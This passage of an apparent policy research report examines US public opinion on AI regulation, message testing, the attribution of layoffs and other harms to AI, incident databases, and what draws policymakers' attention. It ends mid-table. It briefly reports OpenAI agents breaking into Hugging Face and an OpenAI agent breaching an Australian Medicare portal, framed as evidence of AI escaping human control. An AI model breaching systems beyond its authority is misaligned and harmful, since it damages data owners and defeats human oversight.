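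The method ranks messages well because it forces people to choose, but it can't show whether any message works. Participants had to pick a most and a least compelling message even if they found all four moving or all four useless. The test had no control group that read no message, and it did not measure support for any law. A person might want Congress to guard against human extinction and still find a message about their children's safety a better reason to phone a politician. Participants also didn't have to phone anyone, and in Battiston and colleagues' study far fewer people signed a petition than said they would.

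Jobs came first in a test of what would prompt people to act, but focus groups make that result less clear. Trippenbach and colleagues found that participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

Perhaps the jobs messages did well because people worry about jobs, with or without AI. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that inflation and living costs helped. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, they had also found that AI itself ranked below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. They think people see AI as one of many pressures making life harder. If so, the messages work by linking AI to something people already fear, and the harm matters more than the mention of AI. The test can't confirm this, because it had no matching messages about jobs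 lost to imports or children harmed by ordinary social media.

Trippenbach and colleagues say existential risk does badly because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and pay less attention to dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The first reason is the weakest. Focus group participants kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, whose cases they saw as the worst examples of what AI could do to children. Raine was a minor who died by suicide, and coverage linked his death to conversations with a chatbot. A theme that calls such deaths to mind was among the most effective in the test, so people don't simply turn away from death, though they may find it easier to think about another person's than their own.

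The third reason fits the evidence better. Parents can picture losing a child more easily than most people can picture an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that US search interest in "AI regulation" was close to zero until news of suicides linked to AI spread in late August 2025.

A later poll seems to contradict the ranking. In October 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose their top two concerns about AI. Safety and security came first with 44 percent, ahead of the economy and society with 35 percent each. But Navigator, a progressive polling project, grouped cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity under safety and security, so someone worried about scams would choose the same answer as someone worried about extinction. The two results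 could both be right, since the poll is about what worries people and the ranking is about what might get them to act.

### Making catastrophe believable

The message test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The break-in gave speakers a real case to cite when warning that AI could escape human control. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes what happened when a research firm cited it in focus groups. Engagious doesn't name a client, but it recommends a narrative "in support of safety guardrails", so whoever paid for the work presumably wanted such a narrative.

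The firm held two rounds of groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which lines work. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports that participants now found disasters plausible that they would have dismissed as conjecture in July.

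The break-in may deserve less credit than Engagious gives it. The new script also included an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the more popular one that AI is dehumanising. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part, and it didn't randomly assign them to the two scripts. Nobody heard a version in which human hackers had broken into Hugging Face, so we can't tell how much of the horror was due to AI and how much to the hacking.

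Participants in the first round already supported all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis and tighter export controls on chips. The break-in made the most serious risks more believable, but it can't have been necessary for that support. It might still affect how strongly people feel, or which policies they would insist on if they couldn't have all six, but testing that would require a longer study.

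Conservatives in both rounds were more willing to accept particular measures than "more regulation" as an idea, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Pollsters who ask only about "more regulation" may therefore understate what conservatives would accept. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

The findings of Engagious and of Trippenbach and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, since neither found that abstract warnings of catastrophe move many people. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an apparent exception, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion, but they argue that its viewers already knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If a frightening message needs a real precedent, the break-in may have given AI campaigners a small one, and existential risk may no longer rank as low as it did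 in October 2025.

### High support, low priority

Polls since the summer of 2026 confirm that support for regulation is broad. Navigator found in October that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, including 74 percent of Democrats, 61 percent of Republicans and even 57 percent of people who said they loved the technology. Twelve percent wanted less. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey in which 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) describes a University of Southern California survey in which most people wanted more regulation of both AI and data centres, and distrust of large technology companies crossed party lines.

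People can say they support regulating AI without fearing it or accepting any trade-off. The survey for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, for example, asked people how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", without mentioning what the rules would be or who would pay for them.

People are less sure when asked about an actual law. In April, YouGov asked whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws. Forty percent opposed this, 31 percent supported it, and 30 percent weren't sure, nearly three times as many as on the general question. People also disagree about who should regulate AI. When Navigator let people pick the three bodies they most trusted to do it, 33 percent chose a new federal agency and 48 percent chose independent experts. The Harvard CAPS/Harris figure of 74 percent for an agency is much higher, but those voters weren't choosing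 from the same list.

People can also want regulation without thinking about it much. Navigator asked people to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The table shows those answers beside Navigator's figures for regulation. A dash means Navigator's October report gives no figure for that month.

| Share of Americans (percent) | December 2025 | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
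|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want more regulation of AI | 60 | – | – | 66 |
| Put AI among the top five issues | 7 | 11 | 16 | 21 |

Support for more regulation rose by a tenth, while the share of people who saw AI as a priority tripled. Even then, at least two-thirds of those who wanted more regulation left AI out of their top five. People came to choose AI as often as crime or taxes, but far more chose inflation and the cost of living (61 percent), jobs and the economy (44 percent) or health care (41 percent). Fewer would probably have mentioned AI if Navigator had asked what Congress should work on without giving them a list, because a list reminds people of it.

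Other polls had similar results. Shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, voters' top priorities in Gallup's poll were the economy, health care and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). In May, Pew Research Center found that health care costs, the deficit and inflation were prominent among the problems Americans considered big for the nation (Shepard, 2026, *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*).

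People may want rules for AI but not make them a priority, because they expect AI to affect society more than themselves. In the YouGov survey, 61 percent thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19 percent thought it would affect their own lives a lot. Forty-six percent expected bad effects on society, and 28 percent expected bad effects on their own lives. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults (2026) found a similar gap in October 2025, when 48.6 percent considered AI very or extremely risky for society and 34.7 percent considered it that risky for the average American. This would also help explain why messages about jobs and children did best in the message test, since they make the danger more personal.

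Distrust of politicians could be another reason. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping it under human control. But 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats and 21 percent trusted the Republicans. Voters who see no difference between the parties on an issue have little reason to base their vote on it.

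Eight in ten people can want priority for human control while only one in five put AI in their top five, because AP-NORC asked how important human control should be within the government's approach to AI, not how it compared with petrol prices or hospital bills. Politicians therefore feel less pressure to pass a law than the first figure alone suggests, even though few people would object to one.

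### Before and after July 2026

No published poll series seems to have asked the same question about regulation shortly before and shortly after the July break-in at Hugging Face, so it is hard to tell from polls whether the break-in changed public opinion. YouGov's survey was in April, and AP-NORC's was in September. The Reuters/Ipsos poll that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, in which 71 percent feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, dates from 2025.

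Comparing polls from different companies doesn't reliably show whether support changed after the break-in. In YouGov's April poll, 75 percent wanted more regulation, compared with 66 percent in Navigator's October poll. The gap is more likely to come from the companies' questions and samples than from a fall in support, since Navigator's own figures rose.

Navigator's series is the only one here that spans July, but its earlier figure for regulation is from December 2025, so the six-point rise could have happened at any time in the following ten months. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, sampling error alone could produce a difference of about four points, so opinion probably did shift, though perhaps not by much.

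The share of people who put AI in their top five priorities rose by 4 points in the eight months from December to August, reaching 11 percent, and then by another 10 points in the two months to October. Something seems to have pushed AI up the list in late summer and early autumn, soon after the break-in became known.

Any of several other developments could have made people think more about AI, even if they had never heard of the Hugging Face break-in. AI was already becoming more important to voters before then. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that works with Democrats, ranked it 29th of 39 issues but found that it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that by September, 27 percent of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7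 points from a year earlier. The midterm campaign was also under way, and data centres had become an issue in their own right.

Most of the people in Engagious's August groups hadn't heard about the break-in. If they were typical, few Americans could have been reacting to it directly by then. It could have influenced them later, as coverage spread, or indirectly, through politicians and journalists who followed it closely. A pollster could have checked by asking people in October whether they knew about the break-in and whether those who did were more likely to make AI a priority. Even that would leave some doubt, because people who already cared about AI were the most likely to have read the news.

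## When AI is named as the cause, how often is that right?

Voters who give AI a higher priority are mostly reacting to accounts of events from companies, officials and journalists, and those accounts can be wrong in different ways. A company may blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway. A news report may present AI as the whole cause of an accident when a careless supervisor contributed as much. AI may also help to cause a harm that nobody attributes to it. The Australian government, for instance, learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026).

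Researchers would need a sample of harms with independently established causes to measure how often attributions to AI are right. No such sample seems to exist. Layoffs are the best-measured case, because one firm counts the reasons employers give, and economists and government statisticians measure what happens to jobs.

### How the layoff count works

Employers pay Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago outplacement firm, to help the people they lay off find new work. The firm also publishes a monthly count of job cuts, which it compiles from sources such as public statements and government filings, according to HR Dive. The count has had a separate category for AI since 2023. The firm records the reason an employer gives for the cuts and doesn't check whether it is true.

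In 2025, American employers announced 1,206,374 job cuts and attributed 54,836 of them, or 4.5 percent, to AI, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). From January to November 2026, they attributed 142,393 of 692,510 cuts to AI, about 21 percent, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The rise in the share overstates the growth in cuts attributed to AI, because total cuts fell by 41 percent from the same months of 2025. The number attributed to AI was 2.6 times as high, while the share more than quadrupled. The 2025 total included nearly 300,000 cuts from the federal government's cost-cutting drive (DOGE).

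The categories in the 2025 report add up exactly to the total, so the firm files each job cut under a single reason. But employers often have several reasons. The insurer Allstate, for example, cited AI as one factor in its job cuts in November 2026. In such cases, the count must either treat AI as the only cause of a job cut or leave AI out.

In mid-2025, Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, suspected that some companies were hiding AI cuts under the vaguer label "technological update" because they "don't want press on it". The table shows the running totals for that year, and its September figures come from Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025).

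| Job cuts announced in 2025, up to the end of | Attributed to AI | Attributed to a "technological update" |
|---|---|---|
| June | 75 | about 20,000 |
| September | 17,375 | 20,219 |
| December | 54,836 | 20,219 |

Employers almost stopped citing technological updates in July, just as they began to cite AI in large numbers. Different companies made the cuts in each half of the year, so some of the shift could reflect a real change in why jobs were cut. But AI is unlikely to have caused 75 job cuts in six months and nearly 55,000 in the next six. At least part of the increase probably came from companies becoming willing to say "AI". If AI really caused every cut attributed to technological updates, its share of the 2025 job cuts would be 6.2 percent instead of 4.5.

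The monthly figures for 2026 are just as erratic. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. A few big announcements can produce such swings. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and named AI among its reasons. According to the November *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790. Most of the sector's total therefore probably came from one company's plan for the next four years, and some of those jobs may never be cut.

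### Against all layoffs

Most layoffs never make the news. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), based on a sample of about 21,000 workplaces, puts layoffs and discharges at 1.8 million in June 2026 and 1.7 million in July. The figure for January was 1.6 million. Taking 1.7 million as a typical month gives an estimate for January to November:

11 × 1.7 million = 18.7 million layoffs and discharges

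142,393 / 18.7 million ≈ 0.8 percent

For every job cut that employers publicly attributed to AI, they laid off or dismissed about 130 people. The comparison is rough because the official figure includes people sacked for misconduct and seasonal workers whose jobs ended, while the Challenger count includes cuts planned for later years and some early retirements.

AI's actual share could be higher than 0.8 percent, because all announced cuts make up less than 4 percent of the official total and nobody records why the other employers laid people off. If AI were behind the same 21 percent of those layoffs, about 3.8 million people would have lost their jobs to it in eleven months. Only wider labour data can show whether that figure is plausible.

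### Looking for displacement in the wider data

The forecasting firm Oxford Economics concluded in January 2026 that companies weren't replacing workers with AI on a significant scale, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*. If they were, output per remaining worker should be growing faster, and the firm found that it generally wasn't. It suspected some companies of presenting ordinary layoffs as good news by attributing them to AI.

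The productivity test can rule out mass replacement, but it is far too imprecise to check what companies say about their own cuts. The United States has roughly 160 million payroll jobs. If AI had fully replaced all 142,393 workers in the 2026 count with no loss of output, output per worker would have risen by less than 0.1 percent. That increase would be too small to distinguish from normal changes in productivity growth, so Oxford's figures can't show whether the employers in the count were telling the truth.

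The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looked at the mix of occupations instead. If AI were eliminating certain kinds of work, the proportions of workers in occupations such as programming, clerical work and nursing should be changing unusually fast. They had changed somewhat since ChatGPT's release in 2022, but not fast enough to suggest a large disruption (Rogelberg, 2026, *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*). People who had lost jobs with high exposure to AI were also not staying unemployed for longer. In a later analysis, the Budget Lab found that layoffs in the information sector, which includes media and technology companies, had been rising since December 2025, but the Lab couldn't link the rise directly to AI.

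The most careful test is *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026), written for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference in July 2026. The paper ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with, then compares how job postings and job losses changed in more and less exposed occupations as generative AI spread. The estimates showed slightly fewer postings and slightly more people leaving work in the more exposed occupations, as we would expect if AI were displacing workers, but none differed significantly from zero. They were precise enough to rule out anything close to mass displacement. American workers, by contrast, put their own chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20 percent on average.

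Official figures for the autumn show a similar pattern. In October 2026, the layoff rate was 1 percent, near its historic low, and job openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). Both fields contain many of the jobs that seem most vulnerable to AI. A loss of 3.8 million jobs to AI would be hard to reconcile with this evidence, though a loss of a few hundred thousand would be consistent with it.

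### Jobs that never appear

An employer can also reduce its workforce without laying anyone off, by leaving vacancies unfilled or hiring two trainees where it used to hire five. The people who miss out never had the job, so there is no layoff announcement to count.

The strongest evidence that AI is reducing employment concerns early-career workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, used ADP payroll records to follow employment by age and occupation. The August 2025 version found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no comparable fall. The study compared jobs within the same firms, so a bad year for a whole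 company can't explain the result. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, found that junior employment also fell at firms that adopted generative AI relative to firms that didn't, mainly because the adopters hired fewer juniors.

These findings are compatible with those of Hartley and colleagues, who looked at whole occupations. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 8 percent of the jobs in an occupation, a 13 percent fall in their employment reduces the occupation's total employment by only about 1 percent, which is easy to miss.

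Oxford Economics instead attributes young graduates' troubles to a weak job market and a glut of people with degrees. That could explain a general rise in graduate unemployment, but it less easily explains a fall in employment concentrated in the occupations that AI can do best. Over-hiring by technology companies during the pandemic is a stronger alternative explanation, because many jobs exposed to AI are in software, and companies that over-hire often stop recruiting juniors first. The comparison within firms only partly rules this out, since a company could have over-hired programmers but not accountants. AI is probably one cause of the decline, but its exact share is uncertain.

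In June 2026, Goldman Sachs used a model to estimate that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Its economists found the losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Employers attribute a similar number of job cuts to AI, about 13,000 a month on average, but these may not be the same jobs. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, thinks AI is enabling much of the decline in hiring, but doesn't find the big layoff announcements very credible. If she is right, employers are overstating AI's role in well-publicized layoffs, and its effect on hiring goes largely unreported.

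### Why a company might name AI

AI-washing means attributing layoffs to AI when other reasons mainly explain them. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, thinks chief executives do this to avoid admitting to investors that they handled tariffs, lower immigration or an uncertain economy badly. A company that hired too many people in 2021 can likewise avoid admitting its mistake by saying that AI lets it do more with fewer people. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, says companies often state only that they *expect* AI to cover the work. They may sincerely believe this, but it means AI has not yet replaced the workers.

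Citing AI as the reason for layoffs doesn't reliably raise a company's share price. A Financial Times analysis, republished by The Irish Times in August 2026, found that fewer than half of the AI-related layoff announcements of the previous year were followed by a rise in the share price the next day. Over the following 30 trading days, the companies did almost 10 percent worse than the Nasdaq index. Executives may still have cited AI to please investors. They may have expected a reward that didn't come, and a company that blamed falling sales might have done even worse. Many of the companies were software firms whose shares had already fallen because investors thought AI would hurt their business.

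When some companies name AI as a cause of layoffs, they mean that they cut jobs to free up money for it. The software company Atlassian said that cutting 1,600 roles would help fund its investment in AI. Meta cut about 1,000 jobs in its metaverse division as it moved money to AI devices. AI did contribute to layoffs like these, but not by replacing the workers. This matters for policy because retraining people to work with AI won't help much if their employer cut their jobs to fund AI investment.

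Other attributions are more believable. Salesforce cut 4,000 customer support jobs in 2025, and language models can answer routine customer questions. An auditor could test a claim like this by checking whether software now handles the enquiries, whether the company later rehired for the same roles or moved them abroad, and whether it cut as deeply in jobs that AI can't do. Nobody seems to have done this for a representative sample of the layoffs in the Challenger count, so the share that is AI-washing is unknown.

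### The strike on a school in Minab

Companies may want credit for using AI, but that motive doesn't apply to a military disaster. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled military system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing American officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

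The officials' explanations are compatible. Suppose an old record wrongly listed the school as a military building. Software that relied on the record would repeat the mistake, and an officer who checked only what the software displayed would approve the target. The software would have worked as designed, as Palantir might point out, but the military would still have relied on it too much. Both "AI bombed a school" and "the intelligence was out of date" would be poor summaries of such a case.

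Whether the system caused the strike depends on whether people would have hit the same building without it. A pace of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, suggests that nobody spent long on each but doesn't prove it, because many officers can work at once and may have checked some targets weeks earlier. To settle the question, an investigator would need to know who or what proposed the target, how old the images were, who received the warnings, and what the person who approved the strike saw on the screen.

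The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's language model, at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Everyone who has offered an explanation has something to protect. Officials who blame AI may be shielding colleagues who ignored a warning, and Palantir has a product to defend. So far, officials have named AI as one of several causes, but it is too early to say that it was the main one.

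### The deepfakes of 2024

Researchers could compare the widespread fear of election deepfakes with what happened. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years and cited AI as a reason. The same month, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary. With elections due in dozens of countries, many people expected a flood of such fakes.

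The expected flood of deceptive AI content in the 2024 elections didn't come. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case that Wired magazine had collected from that year's elections worldwide. In 39 of the 78 cases, there was no intent to deceive. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI newsreaders to protect themselves from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that content similar to the deceptive cases would usually have been cheap to make without AI. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, an American education charity, in which misleading content made with ordinary editing or false captions was about seven times as common as AI fakes. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections.

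All these counts include only fakes that somebody noticed, so they may have missed some in private messages, and Meta was assessing its own platforms. The counts also can't show how anyone voted. But they do show that the label "AI disinformation" often overstated AI's role. Someone could mislead voters without AI by putting a false caption on an old photograph.

Politicians can also name AI falsely, and this excuse becomes more useful as people worry more about deepfakes. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that AI had produced a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport. Many witnesses and other recordings confirmed that the crowd was real.

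The reassuring counts from 2024 apply to that year's technology and tactics. In October 2026, OpenAI said that a Russian influence operation had used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and that some of its claims had spread far enough to draw official denials (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). Research has also moved from fake videos to conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion about an economic policy on 3,160 people. A single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot moved opinion by 21 percentage points, whereas eight weeks of covert arguments moved it by the equivalent of one point. If AI does sway an election, it may do so through conversations, where fact-checkers would have no fake to find.

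### What incident databases count

Researchers and policymakers who want to look beyond layoffs and elections often turn to databases of AI incidents. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, examined two of the best known. The AI Incidents Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is largely automated. A commercial service monitors news around the world, and software groups the articles into incidents and classifies the harm. Each incident's headline and summary come from whichever of its articles is on the most visited website. The AI Incident Database relies on reports that people submit, and in August 2024 it held 3,545 news reports about 721 incidents.

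Because both databases depend on the news, they repeat its mistakes about causes. Ledford's example is a recruiting tool at Amazon that ranked women below men. Some articles blamed sexist data, while others wrongly described the tool's output as better than human judgment. Filing these articles under one incident doesn't establish which is right. The OECD's rule for choosing a summary favours popular articles, which aren't necessarily accurate, so it can select a well-known outlet's early mistake over a specialist's later correction.

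The databases also include harms that haven't happened. Ledford found 600 incidents in the OECD monitor that affected American workers between January 2023 and August 2024. The monitor classed 35 percent of them as future threats, compared with 25 percent of all its incidents. In arts, entertainment and recreation, the figure was 70 percent. Ledford links that sector's prominence among the incidents affecting workers to news coverage of copyright disputes and the Hollywood strikes. Actors and screenwriters may well face a serious threat from AI, but they also get more press attention than workers such as claims clerks.

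Even finding the relevant incidents is difficult. The AI Incident Database had no category for harm to workers, so Ledford searched its articles for words such as "hiring" and "compensation" and then read the results. The search for "compensation" returned 33 incidents, but only 11 involved harm to workers. Ledford found 57 incidents of harm to workers in total. A policymaker who relied on a keyword search alone could easily get a count several times too high, or miss cases whose articles used different words.

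A rising number of incidents is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose AI causes 1,000 serious harms every year, and journalists report 100 of them one year and 200 the next because their readers have become more interested in AI. Recorded incidents will double, although the number of harms has stayed the same. Recorded incidents can also fall while harms rise, if AI failures become so common that they stop being news. A firm that quietly stops hiring junior programmers gives journalists no event to report, so it is unlikely to appear in either database.

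## Do events attributed to AI change what policymakers attend to?

Politicians learn about most AI harms from the news, so an accident or scandal attributed to AI could put the subject on their agenda even if the attribution is wrong. Researchers can test this by measuring politicians' attention to AI over time and checking what precedes changes in it. The political scientist Daniel Schiff has done this for the early years of American AI policy.

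### Does the public lead Congress?

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, counted weekly messages about AI from January 2017 to December 2019. The data covered about 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, posts about AI by members of Congress, and New York Times articles mentioning "artificial intelligence". Schiff used keywords to identify three frames: innovation (growth and productivity), ethics (including bias, rights and safety) and competition with other countries, above all China.

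Two counts that both rise over time will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Schiff dealt with this by using ARIMA models, which allow for the tendency of a count to continue from its recent level. For all AI messages, the model of Congress and the public was

C(t) = a + b × P(t) + e(t)

e(t) = e(t − 1) + u(t) + θ × u(t − 1)

C(t) is the number of congressional posts in week t, P(t) is the number of public posts that week, and e(t) is everything else that affects Congress. The second line carries e over from one week to the next and adds a new shock, u(t). As a result, b mostly reflects whether the two counts rise and fall together from week to week, not whether they share a long-term trend.

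When public posts rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress posted about AI 1.49 more times that week, 22.4 percent above their usual 6.66 posts. An equivalent rise in New York Times coverage was associated with 13.1 percent more congressional posts. In the other direction, a rise in congressional posts was associated with only 2.4 percent more public posts.

The model compares posts within the same week, so it can't show whether the public or Congress moved first, although these figures seem to show the public leading. The link was about equally clear in both directions (p = 0.003 and p = 0.002). Part of the gap between 22 and 2 percent arises because Congress posted so little about AI that one or two extra messages made a large percentage difference, while the public posted more than 31,000 times a week.

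Schiff's second method, vector autoregression, is a better test because it predicts each group's posts from what all three groups did in the previous two weeks. If N(t) is the number of New York Times articles, the equation for Congress is

C(t) = a + b₁C(t − 1) + b₂C(t − 2) + c₁P(t − 1) + c₂P(t − 2) + d₁N(t − 1) + d₂N(t − 2) + u(t)

If public posts help predict what Congress does next, c₁ and c₂ will differ from zero. Public attention accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in congressional attention, and Congress had no detectable influence on the public. The exact share depends on an assumption about who reacts first within a week, but the result suggests that public discussion of AI tended to come slightly before congressional discussion.

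Schiff expected the public to have a special influence on policymakers' attention to ethics, but found none. A rise in public posts about ethics went with 13.1 percent more congressional posts about it, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.149). For innovation, the increase was 20.2 percent and significant. Schiff concludes that policymakers may listen only when people discuss AI's economic side. This goes too far, because the published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval for ethics of about −5 to 31 percent, which includes the innovation result. The public may have had as much influence on attention to ethics as on attention to innovation, though the study provides no evidence that it had more.

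The ethics frame appeared in almost none of Congress's posts about AI in early 2017 and in about half by the end of 2019. Its share of the public's posts about AI rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent, so something other than those posts must have driven most of the change in Congress.

Events could have driven the posts by both the public and Congress, but the models leave events out, as Schiff acknowledges. In March 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. If the public posted about a crash like that on Monday and members of Congress did so on Thursday, the first model would link the two groups, even though both were reacting to the crash. People who use the hashtag #AI are also more interested in technology than most voters, and a post takes a politician far less effort than a hearing or a bill.

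### What the strategy documents cited

In an earlier study, *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed about 2,300 pages from 63 documents that the US government had selected as its key AI strategy documents for 2016 to 2020. Schiff coded each relevant paragraph for the problems, solutions and events it mentioned, and found 274 mentions of focusing events.

Schiff's definition was broader than Birkland's, which covers only sudden events that cause harm or suggest it could happen. Schiff also included technical advances, military developments and AI victories in games. Nearly 96 percent of the mentions were of these events or others related to the economy, experts or international rivalry. Forty documents mentioned at least one such event, and only ten mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest. Biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests, sexist hiring algorithms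 and self-driving car crashes had all made headlines, but the documents hardly mentioned them.

When federal agencies used events to explain why AI mattered, they mostly chose events that made AI look powerful or rivals look threatening. The scandals may still have had some influence. An official might start worrying about bias because of a news story but write only about "fairness", and 57 of the 63 documents discussed ethics. Strategy documents also exist largely to promote research and investment. One person did all the coding, so nobody checked whether another reader would have classified the events the same way.

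### When governments ask

Governments can also ask the public directly which harms matter. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared consultations on AI in Australia, the United States and Colombia. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. That is about 19 per million people in Australia and one or two per million in the other two countries.

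Australia's 2023 consultation was under way when a royal commission published its final report on Robodebt, a scheme that had unlawfully used automated calculations to reclaim welfare payments. The scandal may have made Australians more willing to take part, as Aaronson and Moreno suggest, but Australia also gave people eight weeks to respond and held roundtables and a virtual town hall, while Colombia gave them just over a week. The American consultation had a narrower subject, whether AI developers should release their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and included 52 sub-questions.

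Aaronson and Moreno judged that none of the three governments was truly responsive. Colombia published its final plan six days after comments closed, with no visible changes to its structure or content. The judgment seems harsh on Australia, which published a response setting out people's concerns and created a temporary expert group to design "guardrails" for AI. Still, people who want a government to act on an AI harm can't expect much from submitting comments.

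### Attention without a disaster

Officials' attention to AI can also grow when nobody has been hurt. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys of about 500 local elected officials in spring 2022 and a similar number a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, and among Republicans from 43 to 68 percent. The researchers can't rule out other causes, but ChatGPT's release is a more obvious explanation than any single harm. State legislators also introduced 191 bills related to AI in 2023, more than five times as many as in 2022.

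The political scientist Chinnu Parinandi studied 181 state bills from 2018 to 2022 (*Making AI policy*, Niskanen Center, 2025). States were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation rose. Parinandi thinks lawmakers feared blame for measures the public might associate with lost jobs, and have treated AI as "a fairly normal policy problem".

Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs also influence what policymakers attend to. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators and studied how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed early AI laws. They found that entrepreneurs practised "subsystem shopping", presenting AI as a matter for whichever policy area offered the least resistance. Someone worried about biased algorithms could present them as a problem of insurance pricing and avoid an argument about race and policing. The survey's response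 rate was only about 2 percent, but the case studies show that a law can pass without a crisis because someone took it to a receptive committee.

This makes it hard to tell whether an event led to a law because it was attributed to AI. Officials may already have been preparing the law, or they may have responded to the harm itself and would have done the same whatever its cause.

### Four events and the official response

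The table compares four events that officials did respond to. The dates for the Australian breach are in local time.

| | Teenagers' deaths after chatbot use | Break-in at Hugging Face | Breach of a Medicare portal | Waymo cars in a freeway closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of event | February 2024 and April 2025 | July 2026 | 19 June 2026 | By 11 November 2026 |
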